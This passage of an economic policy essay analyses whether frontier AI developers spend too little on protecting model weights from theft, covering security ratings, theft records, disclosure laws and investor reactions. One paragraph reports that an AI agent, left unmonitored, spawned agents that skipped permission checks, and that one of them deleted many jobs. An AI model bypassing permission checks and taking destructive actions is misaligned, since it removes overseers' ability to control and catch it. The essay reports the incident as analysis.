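Each developer then gains by being slightly harder to rob than the other. Suppose the thief is equally likely to attack either one, an attack has a 20% chance of success, and a theft would cost the victim $10 billion. A small security improvement at one developer diverts the attack to the other. This saves the first developer $1 billion on average, but the thief is almost as likely to succeed as before.

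The second developer can respond by spending a little more than the first, and the first can then do the same. But a developer can also accept that it will be the target. It would then spend $457 million, as in the main example, and its spending and expected loss would total $1.16 billion, so it would never spend more than that to send the thief elsewhere. If either developer always spent a fixed sum below $1.16 billion, the other could spend slightly more. In equilibrium, each therefore spends an unpredictable amount between $0.46 billion and $1.16 billion, averaging $0.93 billion.

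Whether this is too much depends on the external loss. In the next table, the social optimum is the amount each developer should spend when both defend themselves equally.

| External loss | Average spending per developer | Social optimum per developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.93 billion | $0.25 billion | Far too much |
| $10 billion | $0.93 billion | $0.46 billion | Too much |
| $40 billion | $0.93 billion | $0.87 billion | About right |
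| $90 billion | $0.93 billion | $1.33 billion | Too little |

Two developers of harmless models would waste most of this money, because each would be diverting thieves to the other. When the models are dangerous, the same rivalry is useful because each round of spending makes both developers harder to steal from. The rivalry reduces underinvestment in security but may not eliminate it.

The diversion effect is probably weaker against states, because it requires a thief who has to choose between targets. Dean's summary of RAND's attacker classes puts standard operations by leading cyber institutions at more than 100 a year worldwide. A state with such resources could attack every frontier developer at once. It might also want one particular model because it is the best. A criminal group with a small team is much more likely to move on to an easier victim.

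Diversion also requires thieves to know which developers are easier to rob. They can see guards and fences, and published security levels or outside ratings could help them compare developers. Because thieves can't tell who has hidden alarms, like Lojack transmitters in cars, these protect other developers too and may persuade some thieves to give up. Each developer would therefore tend to buy too few.

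### Too little of some protections and too much of others

Rivals and attackers therefore affect some kinds of protection more than others.

| Protection | Likely spending | When this could change |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks and other slow measures, in a close race | Too little | A theft would cost the developer a large lead |
| A host's protection of its copy | Too little | The developer pays for it by contract, and outsiders have little to lose |
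| Security research that everyone can use | Too little | One developer gains enough to pay for it alone |
| Hidden alarms that deter thieves in general | Too little | The developer is almost the only target |
| Visible barriers that divert thieves to a rival | Too much | A theft would do great harm to outsiders |

A single developer can make several of these mistakes at once. Suppose it spends $300 million on conspicuous guards and barriers that mostly divert criminals to its competitors, but rejects a $100 million isolation measure because it would delay the next model by a month. Its security budget might be as large as society would want, even though its weights remain poorly protected against theft by a state.

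## Is there evidence that developers spend too little?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. If the reviews are right, the two companies probably can't protect their weights from a capable state. But a low security level could have causes other than spending too little.

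### Current security ratings

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, said on the record that neither fully meets SL3. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description and said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

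Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company protects its weights. According to Faisal's summary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its current protections, called ASL-3, to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that string together newly discovered software flaws. Faisal adds that Anthropic considers its security not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The company says it is investing heavily to improve.

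These admissions fit the reported ratings fairly well. SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals, so Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders could explain why reviewers rated it slightly below SL3. Anthropic also says that no other frontier developer can stop the attackers Anthropic excludes. That claim is weaker evidence, since Anthropic presumably knows no more about its rivals' systems than RAND knew about Anthropic's.

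Anthropic's objection to the ratings is reasonable, but outside reviewers could make mistakes in either direction. They may not know about a defence that the company keeps secret, or about a flaw in a defence. The blog's summary describes one such flaw. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the unmonitored agents only because of the deletions.

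Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Among other things, it limits how fast data can leave its systems, requires two people to approve access to the weights, and makes staff with special privileges log in again every hour. Anthropic introduced some of these controls in May 2025 to protect the weights from non-state attackers. The August report includes caveats about six of the ten controls, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and didn't say which controls they cover. This makes the controls hard for outsiders to judge, though the redactions may be sensible because the caveats could help a thief.

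Evidence about other developers is thinner. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all the developers whose policies it compared promised to protect more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves, but a company can break such a promise or interpret it loosely.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended SL2 for models that reach its danger thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The company warned that its adoption of such measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too, which is an example of interdependent security.

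xAI, the developer of the Grok models, wrote in its August 2025 risk framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state thief. That is close to the aim of Anthropic's ASL-3, but it is the company's own assessment. At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, as Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relates from an earlier Financial Times article. A locked building helps against spies on the premises but reveals little about the network.

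Chinese developers often publish their weights, and nobody needs to steal a published model, but their general security still matters for models they haven't released. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats and secret keys. Closing it would have cost very little, so this looks more like carelessness than a decision about costs and benefits.

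### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and the warnings of December 2026 were still about the danger of theft rather than a theft that had happened. The best-known leaks involved people who had received the files legitimately. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online shortly after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model.

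Other intruders and insiders have taken something less than the weights:

- **Google, 2022–2023.** The engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese technology companies. A jury has since convicted Ding of economic espionage.
- **OpenAI, 2023.** A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system. According to the New York Times, the hacker took details of its technology from staff discussions but didn't reach the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI told its employees but not the public.
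- **Anthropic, April 2026.** Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

In the Anthropic case, the contractors could use the model but not copy it, so the company could withdraw their access. The OpenAI case gives more reason to worry that the record of incidents is incomplete, because the public learned of the break-in only when journalists reported it the following year.

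The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because some thefts may never become public. Suppose that each of five developers has a 10% chance of a theft every year, and that the public finds out about 30% of thefts. The chance of three years without a public theft is then 63%. If the yearly risk were only 1%, that chance would be 96%. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should, after three years without a public theft, put the probability of the 1% risk at 60%. If the public found out about 90% of thefts, that probability would be 78%.

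Developers can also miss failures in their own systems for a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests didn't run on traffic from the people who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. The filters don't protect weights, but a similar fault in the systems that do could hide a theft.

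Past thefts might also be a poor guide to future ones, even if the public knew about all of them. Until recently, a rival could get much of what it wanted by training on a model's answers. In its August report, Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as developers block that route and check their customers more carefully. It also expects its weights to be on more computers, at cloud providers whose security varies.

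### Reasons a developer might turn down better protection

Suppose a developer turns down a security measure that costs $200 million. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion. Whether the decision was a mistake, and what kind, depends on how much the measure would have lowered the chance of theft.

| Fall in chance of theft | Expected saving, developer | Expected saving, everyone | Why the developer turned it down |
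|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $250 million | $1.25 billion | Bad management, since the measure would have paid for itself |
| 3 points | $150 million | $750 million | Underinvestment caused by the externality |
| 0.5 points | $25 million | $125 million | Reasonable acceptance of risk |
| Unknown, because nobody can yet supply the measure | – | – | Protection that money can't yet buy |

The developer's security level and total security budget would be the same in every row. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how much each major measure the developer rejected would have cost, how long it would have delayed research, and how much the developer thought it would have reduced the risk. It would also help to know how much of the budget protects weights rather than offices, customer data and executives, and how that amount changed as the models became more dangerous.

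Companies usually spread security spending across salaries, buildings and research in their accounts, so outsiders tend to learn mainly about hiring. According to Constantin, OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and put a 24-year FBI veteran in charge of corporate security, and Anthropic has hired from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Anthropic also warned investors in its stock-market filing that people have applied for jobs there under false identities. These companies clearly take espionage seriously, but even a company that has hired a hundred security experts may still reject the next $200 million measure for the reason in the table's second row.

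### How well each explanation fits

Of the security shortfalls, the one against SL3 is the hardest to explain by a lack of available protection. RAND published its security levels in 2024, and Gekker and colleagues estimated that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year with their own money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised enough to pay for the work. They could have reached SL3 by now had they given it high enough priority, unless the estimate is far too optimistic or the reported ratings are wrong.

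The case of the unmonitored agents is similar, on a smaller scale. After the deletions, Anthropic added controls that would very likely have prevented them, so the controls were available and presumably affordable. Anthropic itself had a lot to lose on that cluster, which suggests that the earlier lack of controls was due to bad management rather than an externality. Companies often fix a problem only after it has hurt them, even when preventing it would have been cheaper.

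The explanation that money can't yet buy protection is much stronger when the attackers are states. By the same estimate, SL4 would take two or three years, and SL5 at least five with government help. Rosen argues that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist expertise from the US government (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Developers can't buy classified intelligence. Anthropic also plans "moonshot" research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, which it intends to complete by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Nobody knows in advance whether such research will succeed.

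But some security measures may be unavailable now because developers underinvested earlier. A developer that began working towards SL4 in mid-2024 might be close to it now. Chip makers and builders are also more likely to develop secure products if customers have been asking for them for years. Someone judging today's security should therefore consider what developers could reasonably have started two or three years ago, as well as what they could buy now.

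Some stronger protection is already in use. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists a version of its models for national security customers that runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work from an approved network. The most capable model in that version was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than Anthropic's best publicly available model at the time. Government customers can evidently get highly isolated models, but that doesn't mean a developer could train its newest model or serve millions of people under the same rules.

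Accepting the risk was probably more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, because the best models of that year could do far less harm than today's, and free models have since overtaken them. Spending hundreds of millions of dollars to protect the 2024 weights from states would have done little for anyone else's safety in the long run, although it would have left the developer better prepared for later models.

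Since then the danger has grown, but Anthropic's standard is still ASL-3. Anthropic introduced that standard in May 2025, when its best model was Claude Opus 4. By August 2026 the same standard covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that thezvi describes as somewhat more capable. In early December, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some of the world's encryption. If ASL-3 was the right level of protection for Claude Opus 4, it is probably too low for models this much more dangerous.

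One reply to this argument is that costs can rise while the standard stays the same, because stopping the same criminal group gets harder when the group has better AI tools. A developer might have doubled its spending just to stay at ASL-3. Another reply is that free models have also improved, so the extra harm from a theft may have grown much less than the frontier models' abilities have. The extra harm has probably still grown, because a few months' lead in breaking into networks is worth more when the leading model can do it without human help.

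Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what AI companies say about risk and what they spend on security. Mehta quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her judgement fits the externality explanation well, because a company can sincerely believe that theft would be a disaster for the world and still set its budget by what theft would cost the company. Her criticism would be much more persuasive with figures showing how much risk the extra spending would remove.

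### Security budgets and breach costs at ordinary companies

Companies outside AI have had many more breaches, so economists can measure their cost. *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) analysed more than 12,000 incidents, including data breaches, privacy violations and phishing. A typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, which was about 0.4% of its yearly revenue and roughly the same as its yearly computer security budget.

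Romanosky concluded that companies may have little financial reason to spend more on security. The Gordon–Loeb model supports this. Under the model, a company should spend at most 37% of its expected loss, so a security budget of $200,000 makes sense only if the company would otherwise expect to lose at least $540,000 a year, the cost of nearly three typical incidents. By this rough comparison, many companies were already spending at least as much as their own losses could justify.

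The externality argument also requires large losses to other people. Romanosky measured costs to the company that had the incident, not to its customers and partners. Small private losses could accompany serious underinvestment or none at all, depending on how much outsiders lose. In the Home Depot breach, card issuers' losses were of the same order as the retailer's. In the calculations for the main example, an external loss of that size produces only a modest shortfall in spending.

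Typical incidents are also a poor guide to the worst ones. A few very expensive breaches make the average cost far higher than the typical cost, and Romanosky had cost figures for only a small minority of the incidents. The loss of a central trade secret is harder to price than legal fees and customer notifications. The theft of a frontier model would probably be one of the rare, expensive cases.

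Share prices give some support to that view. Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003), in *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches*, studied 43 breaches at American companies between 1995 and 2000. Companies lost about 5% of their market value when intruders reached confidential information, while other kinds of breach had no significant effect. Investors seem to treat the loss of valuable information as more serious than a brief website outage, so a publicly traded developer may lose more from a known theft than Romanosky's typical company. However, the sample is small and old, and none of the companies sold anything like a frontier model.

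The interviews by Gordon and colleagues suggest that executives give little or no weight to harm to others when they set security budgets. A later survey by the same University of Maryland group, *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* (2018), found that companies spent more when they regarded security as an important part of their controls over financial reporting. American law makes the managers of listed companies responsible for those controls, so we would expect this pattern if budgets follow the problems that managers have to answer for. But the survey can't establish the cause, since well-run companies may both spend more on security and take financial controls more seriously.

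Companies may not calculate how much security spending is economically justified. Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 security executives for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015). Most had strong support from senior management, and they tended to choose measures by following security frameworks rather than by calculating returns. A company that does this could spend too much or too little even by its own standards. The problem may be worse for AI developers, because no established framework is based on years of experience with protecting weights.

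### The case that private arrangements already work

Some economists doubt that externalities cause much underinvestment in security. Dourado and Brito argue in *Is There a Market Failure in Cybersecurity?* (2012) that many external benefits come from precautions that companies would buy anyway. If a measure costs a developer $300 million and saves it $500 million, the developer will buy it whether or not outsiders also gain $5 billion. Showing that a theft would do great harm to the world is therefore not enough to show that the developer is turning down a further measure that would be worth its cost to society.

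Benjamin Powell makes a related argument in *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good?* (2005), using evidence from the financial industry. Banks lose money and customers when intruders get in, so they have strong reasons to invest in security. A frontier developer has more of its value in a single file than most banks do. Powell's argument is therefore strongest for theft by criminals who would sell the model to the developer's customers, and weakest for theft by a spy agency that would not.

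Companies can also move losses onto whoever is best placed to prevent them, without any new law. Before October 2015, the banks that issued American payment cards generally paid when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. Card networks then changed their rules so that a shop without a chip reader usually had to pay instead. Visa reported that by March 2019 this kind of fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had installed the readers.

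Informal pressure sometimes works too. In November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled large networks of spam-sending computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight, but it recovered over the following months as the spammers found other hosts.

AI developers have similar relationships with some of the people and companies a theft would hurt. A cloud company that has invested in a developer shares its losses and can demand better security as a condition of hosting the weights. A bank that buys access to a model can ask how well the developer guards it. Employees who worry about misuse can press for more protection or leave for a rival. Some developers also care about the public for its own sake.

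These arrangements work much less well for strangers. The card networks could change who paid for fraud because shops and banks had both agreed to their rules, and because they could trace a counterfeit payment to a particular shop. A hospital that criminals attack with a stolen model has probably never signed a contract with the model's developer, and may not be able to find out which model the criminals used. To pay the developer for better security before a theft, thousands of hospitals, power companies and other possible victims would have to find one another and agree on how much each should contribute, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

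## Can disclosure lead customers and investors to demand more security?

Unlike most people a theft could hurt, customers and shareholders deal directly with the developer and can take their money elsewhere. If they knew how well each developer guards its weights, careless developers might have to improve. Laws that make companies publish such information rely partly on this pressure. The pressure can work only if customers and shareholders can judge the security and have something to gain by acting on the information.

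### Security that buyers cannot see

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can drive good products off the market. Suppose that half of all used cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and the other half are lemons worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they keep their cars, so only lemons remain and the price falls to $4,000. Good cars go unsold even though buyers would pay $8,000 for a car they knew was good.

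Suppose a developer spends $500 million on protecting its weights, and its customers would pay $800 million extra for that protection if they could be sure of it. Customers can't tell whether the weights are protected, because a model gives the same answers however well its developer guards them, and a careless rival can make the same promises. The developer can't charge more, so it saves $500 million by dropping the protection. Unlike the owner of a good car, who withdraws it from sale, the developer stays in the market and sells a less secure product.

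People who buy a defective car eventually find out when it breaks down, and a dealer who sells too many such cars gets a bad reputation. Customers of an AI developer may never learn that its weights were stolen, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. Warranties, a common remedy for hidden defects, have the same weakness here, since a promise to compensate customers after a theft costs the developer nothing if nobody notices it.

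The sellers in Akerlof's model also know the quality of what they sell, but developers don't always know how good their security is. Anthropic discovered its unmonitored agents only because the agents had deleted jobs. A developer's honest statement about its security can therefore be wrong, and a duty to publish can't reveal flaws that the developer hasn't found.

If developers could easily prove how secure they are, a law might be unnecessary. The best-guarded developer would publish its security rating to win customers, the second-best would publish so that nobody took it for the worst, and so on, until customers assumed that any developer that didn't publish had something to hide. This hasn't happened with weights, partly because a convincing check requires deep access to the developer's systems. Anthropic objected to RAND's reported rating on this ground. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,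 Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They could check what a published statement can't prove, though customers would have to trust the evaluators.

### Customers pay to protect their own data

A law firm that sends its clients' contracts to an AI model could lose a lot if an intruder reads them. Many business customers therefore ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of the supplier's controls over the data it handles. How long a developer keeps that data also matters to customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the company's weak third quarter and lists data retention among the problems with its Fable models.

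A theft of the weights doesn't expose the law firm's contracts, so the firm has little reason to pay for better protection, even if it knows exactly how well the developer guards the weights.

Some defences protect both customers' data and the model weights. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account might reach a law firm's contracts and the weights, so customers who insist on secure logins also make the weights safer. But customers have no reason to pay for an isolated research network, or for a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Those measures do little to protect the law firm's contracts and may delay the next model, which the firm wants.

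Other customers might be harmed by a theft. Suppose that attacks with a stolen model would cost 10,000 of a developer's customers $1 million each, and that a $100 million security measure would lower the chance of theft by two percentage points. The measure would save each customer $20,000 on average, so all of them would gain if each paid $10,000 towards it. But any one customer can keep its $10,000 and still be protected if the other 9,999 pay. Publishing the figures would show customers that the measure is worthwhile, but it wouldn't get any of them to pay for it.

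### What Anthropic told its investors

Shareholders bear the developer's private loss, so they have a more direct interest in its security. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, shows what a frontier developer tells them. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, which makes the document more trustworthy than a blog post. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, so readers can infer little about how likely a risk is from seeing it listed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of threats to the business in the roughly 300-page filing, including a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

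Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic also warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth.

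Investors would barely notice the cost of the extra security. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months and infrastructure commitments of $900.9 billion. The $1.99 billion of extra security that was best for society in the main example would be about 0.2% of those commitments. Lost time is a much bigger concern for a company in a race, which fits Brundage's account of why companies resist security measures.

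Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors. That is hard to reconcile with a delay Anthropic chose on its own. The company may have seen theft as a threat to its lead over those rivals, in which case a delay of a few weeks could be worthwhile even for purely commercial reasons.

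Anthropic's shareholders have few ways to make the company increase or reduce its security. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty permits the directors to spend money on preventing losses to others, but it doesn't specify how much, and outsiders can't easily check whether the directors have balanced these interests well.

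Financial analysts tend to count harm to outsiders only when it also hurts the company. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes calls misbehaving AI a real investment risk because it could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployment or a loss of trust among business customers. Rolfes lists higher security costs as another possible consequence. An investor who thinks this way wants the developer to prevent losses that would lower the share price, and regards any further protection as an expense.

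### A delay and a jump in the share price

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted to improve both the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed up 15.86%, adding about $190 billion to the company's value, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. If investors feared delay more than theft, the shares should have fallen.

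정 mentions analysts who think the safety measures increased trust in the company. If investors were rewarding better security, that would support the case for disclosure, but they may have been reacting to other events that day. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and the shares of security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 10%. Alphabet rose 7.4%. Anthropic's shares had dropped below their initial price of $83 the week before, so bargain hunters may have been buying as well.

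Investors may already have known about the delay. The prospectus described a delay of more than a month to protect weights, and if it was the same one, attentive investors had known since at least 19 November. Large share price movements are also normal for a newly listed company. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported a 6% fall in Anthropic's shares before the market opened on the second day of trading.

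Delaying a release to improve security is more credible than a promise to improve it, because the developer gives something up by waiting. A company that didn't care about theft would be less willing to hold back its next model for six weeks. But outsiders can't see whether the delay made the weights any safer, and a developer whose model was late for other reasons could also claim that security was the reason.

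### Share prices after a breach

Economists have better evidence from companies that announced breaches. They compare a company's share price after the news with the price they would expect from the movement of the whole market. Campbell and colleagues found a fall of about 5% when intruders reached confidential information. In *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (2004), Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan studied 66 breaches and found an average fall of 2.1% within two days. In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006), Acquisti, Friedman and Telang studied 79 leaks of personal data and found a fall of only about 0.6%, which faded over the following days.

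Anthropic was worth $1.42 trillion at the end of 30 November, and for a company of that size these percentages correspond to losses of about $9 billion to $71 billion. The low end is close to the $10 billion private loss in the main example, for which the formula gave $457 million in extra spending. For a $71 billion loss, it would give $1.63 billion. The high figure is a good reason to think a listed developer might protect its weights well out of self-interest, at least if its managers expect the public to find out about a theft.

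The figures don't transfer easily to frontier developers, however. The samples are small and include only decades-old breaches that became public. Most of these involved customer data or brief disruption rather than the theft of a company's main product. A fall in the share price also measures only what investors expect the breach to cost the company. If a theft caused $90 billion of damage to hospitals and power companies that could never trace it to the developer, the developer's shares might hardly move.

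Even fully informed shareholders wouldn't ask for the socially optimal amount of security if they cared only about the developer's profits. In the main example, spending the extra $1.53 billion on security would save the developer only $0.48 billion.

Some shareholders, such as large index funds, own part of the AI developer and also part of the banks, utilities and hospital chains that a stolen model could harm. The legal scholar Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), which is about climate change, that diversified investors have a financial reason to reduce one company's pollution when it damages the rest of their holdings. Suppose a fund owns the same fraction of every listed company, and those companies would bear $60 billion of the $90 billion external loss. The fund would want the developer to spend $1.62 billion on security, most of the way to the social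 optimum.

Disclosure could help such a fund a great deal, because the fund has a reason to act on what it learns. But it may have little influence over a particular developer. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust could ignore the fund. Fund managers also receive only a tiny share of any gain, through fees, so they may not think studying a developer's security is worth their time.

### What California and New York require

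California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's legislature amended it to follow the Californian law closely.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
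| What it must cover about weights | Practices for securing unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or copying | Much the same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

"Unreleased" presumably covers the weights of a model that customers use over the internet, since the developer keeps those weights secret. Under SB 53, a developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. It can change the framework but must publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. It may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Neither law sets a minimum level of protection for the weights.

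The thresholds leave gaps. A start-up with nothing to sell doesn't have to publish a framework, even if it has spent billions on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to thresholds based on training computation because small models can be very capable. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A small model is also cheaper for a thief to run. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage on something like a company's yearly spending on AI research, which would include the start-up. That approach suits weight security because the same buildings, staff and networks tend to protect all of a company's models.

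Congress could override both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. The question of a federal override was still open a year later. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "hotly debated" and arguing that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would accept a federal override only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

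### Reporting thefts

Customers and investors can respond to a theft only if they hear about it, so a duty to report thefts could increase the developer's private loss. Suppose that in the main example, the developer loses $4 billion of business after any theft, and another $20 billion if the theft becomes public, because customers move to rivals. If the public learns of 30% of thefts, the developer's average loss from a theft is $10 billion, as before. If a new law raised that share to 90%, the average loss would be $22 billion.

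| Share of thefts that become public | Developer's extra spending | Chance of theft | Cost of the shortfall to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.46 billion | 7.1% | $3.3 billion |
| 90% | $0.80 billion | 4.8% | $1.3 billion |

Customers who leave take their business to rivals, which is a transfer and not a loss to society, so socially optimal spending stays at $1.99 billion. The law closes less than a quarter of the spending gap but removes about 60% of the gap's cost, because the first improvements in security do the most good. The strongest economic argument for disclosure is that a rule that costs little to follow could bring large benefits, even though customers and investors never think about the hospitals.

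The weakness in this argument is that a developer can report only the thefts it finds, and the law gives it a financial reason not to find them. With a 4.8% chance of theft, a developer that looked less carefully and let the share of thefts that become public fall back to 30% would save about $570 million on average. Good monitoring also helps stop thieves before they finish, so few developers would switch it off. But a developer might be slow to buy a better system for discovering thefts that have already succeeded.

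SB 53 does much less than the law in this example. It requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report it. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law doesn't give customers or investors access to them. The office publishes anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The federal rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted for listed companies in 2023 cover incidents that matter to investors. They could leave out a theft that did great harm to other people but little to the company.

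Anthropic's own proposal for federal legislation is broader in some respects. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, publish a risk report at least every six months, and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that developers can't choose the most lenient one. The proposal would also go beyond disclosure by including security requirements for weights.

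Early reports could also reduce the external loss directly, without any action by the developer's customers or investors. A hospital that learns that criminals have a frontier model can install security updates faster and disconnect old machines. For this to work, the warning has to reach the hospital, or an agency that can pass it on, within days.

### Promises that others can enforce

Supporters of disclosure can reply that published frameworks matter even if customers never read them, because a developer can be fined or sued for breaking a published promise. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a fine when a developer doesn't follow its own framework. A $1 million fine is a weak reason to buy a $200 million security measure, but investors can also sue. They sued the software company SolarWinds, which had published a statement describing its security practices, after Russian spies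 hid malicious code in its software. The investors claimed the company had misled them about its security, and SolarWinds settled for $26 million.

That sum is still small compared with the cost of serious protection for weights. Enforcement also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to keeping out cybercriminals breaks the law if it fails to follow the practices it has described, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards". The duty to explain changes reduces this problem a little, since a developer that weakens a clear promise has to do so in public.

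Employees might react more strongly than customers. They can often see how a developer guards its weights, and AI companies compete hard for good researchers. Amodei writes that other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice once recruits turn them down for lacking it, but Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise such practices mainly to fit in at Anthropic. Weight security may also be hard to sell to researchers because it would slow their work. Whatever recruits prefer, SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports could reveal problems that a company has redacted from its published documents.

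Ball and Ramakrishnan give a different reason for disclosure, which is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. They consider this arguably the chief task of frontier AI regulation for now. A government bears much of the external loss on its citizens' behalf, and unlike a single customer, it can make every developer act. Publishing a framework may therefore lead to more security through later legislation, even if it changes nothing in the market.

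To recognise underinvestment, though, lawmakers most need to know which measures a developer has rejected and why, and general descriptions of its security practices don't include that. A developer could hardly publish a list of rejected measures, because thieves could use it, but could give the list to a regulator in confidence. Independent evaluators could check the estimated costs and benefits. If several developers had rejected the same $200 million measure because it would save each of them only $150 million, the regulator could compare the cost with the harm to everyone else that the measure would prevent.

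## Would liability for stolen weights close the gap?

Customers and investors have little reason to pay to protect strangers, but a law could make developers liable when their stolen models harm them. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down hospitals, the law could let the hospitals sue the developer for their losses. A developer that expected such lawsuits would have a financial reason to prevent the theft.

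### How damages would change the budget

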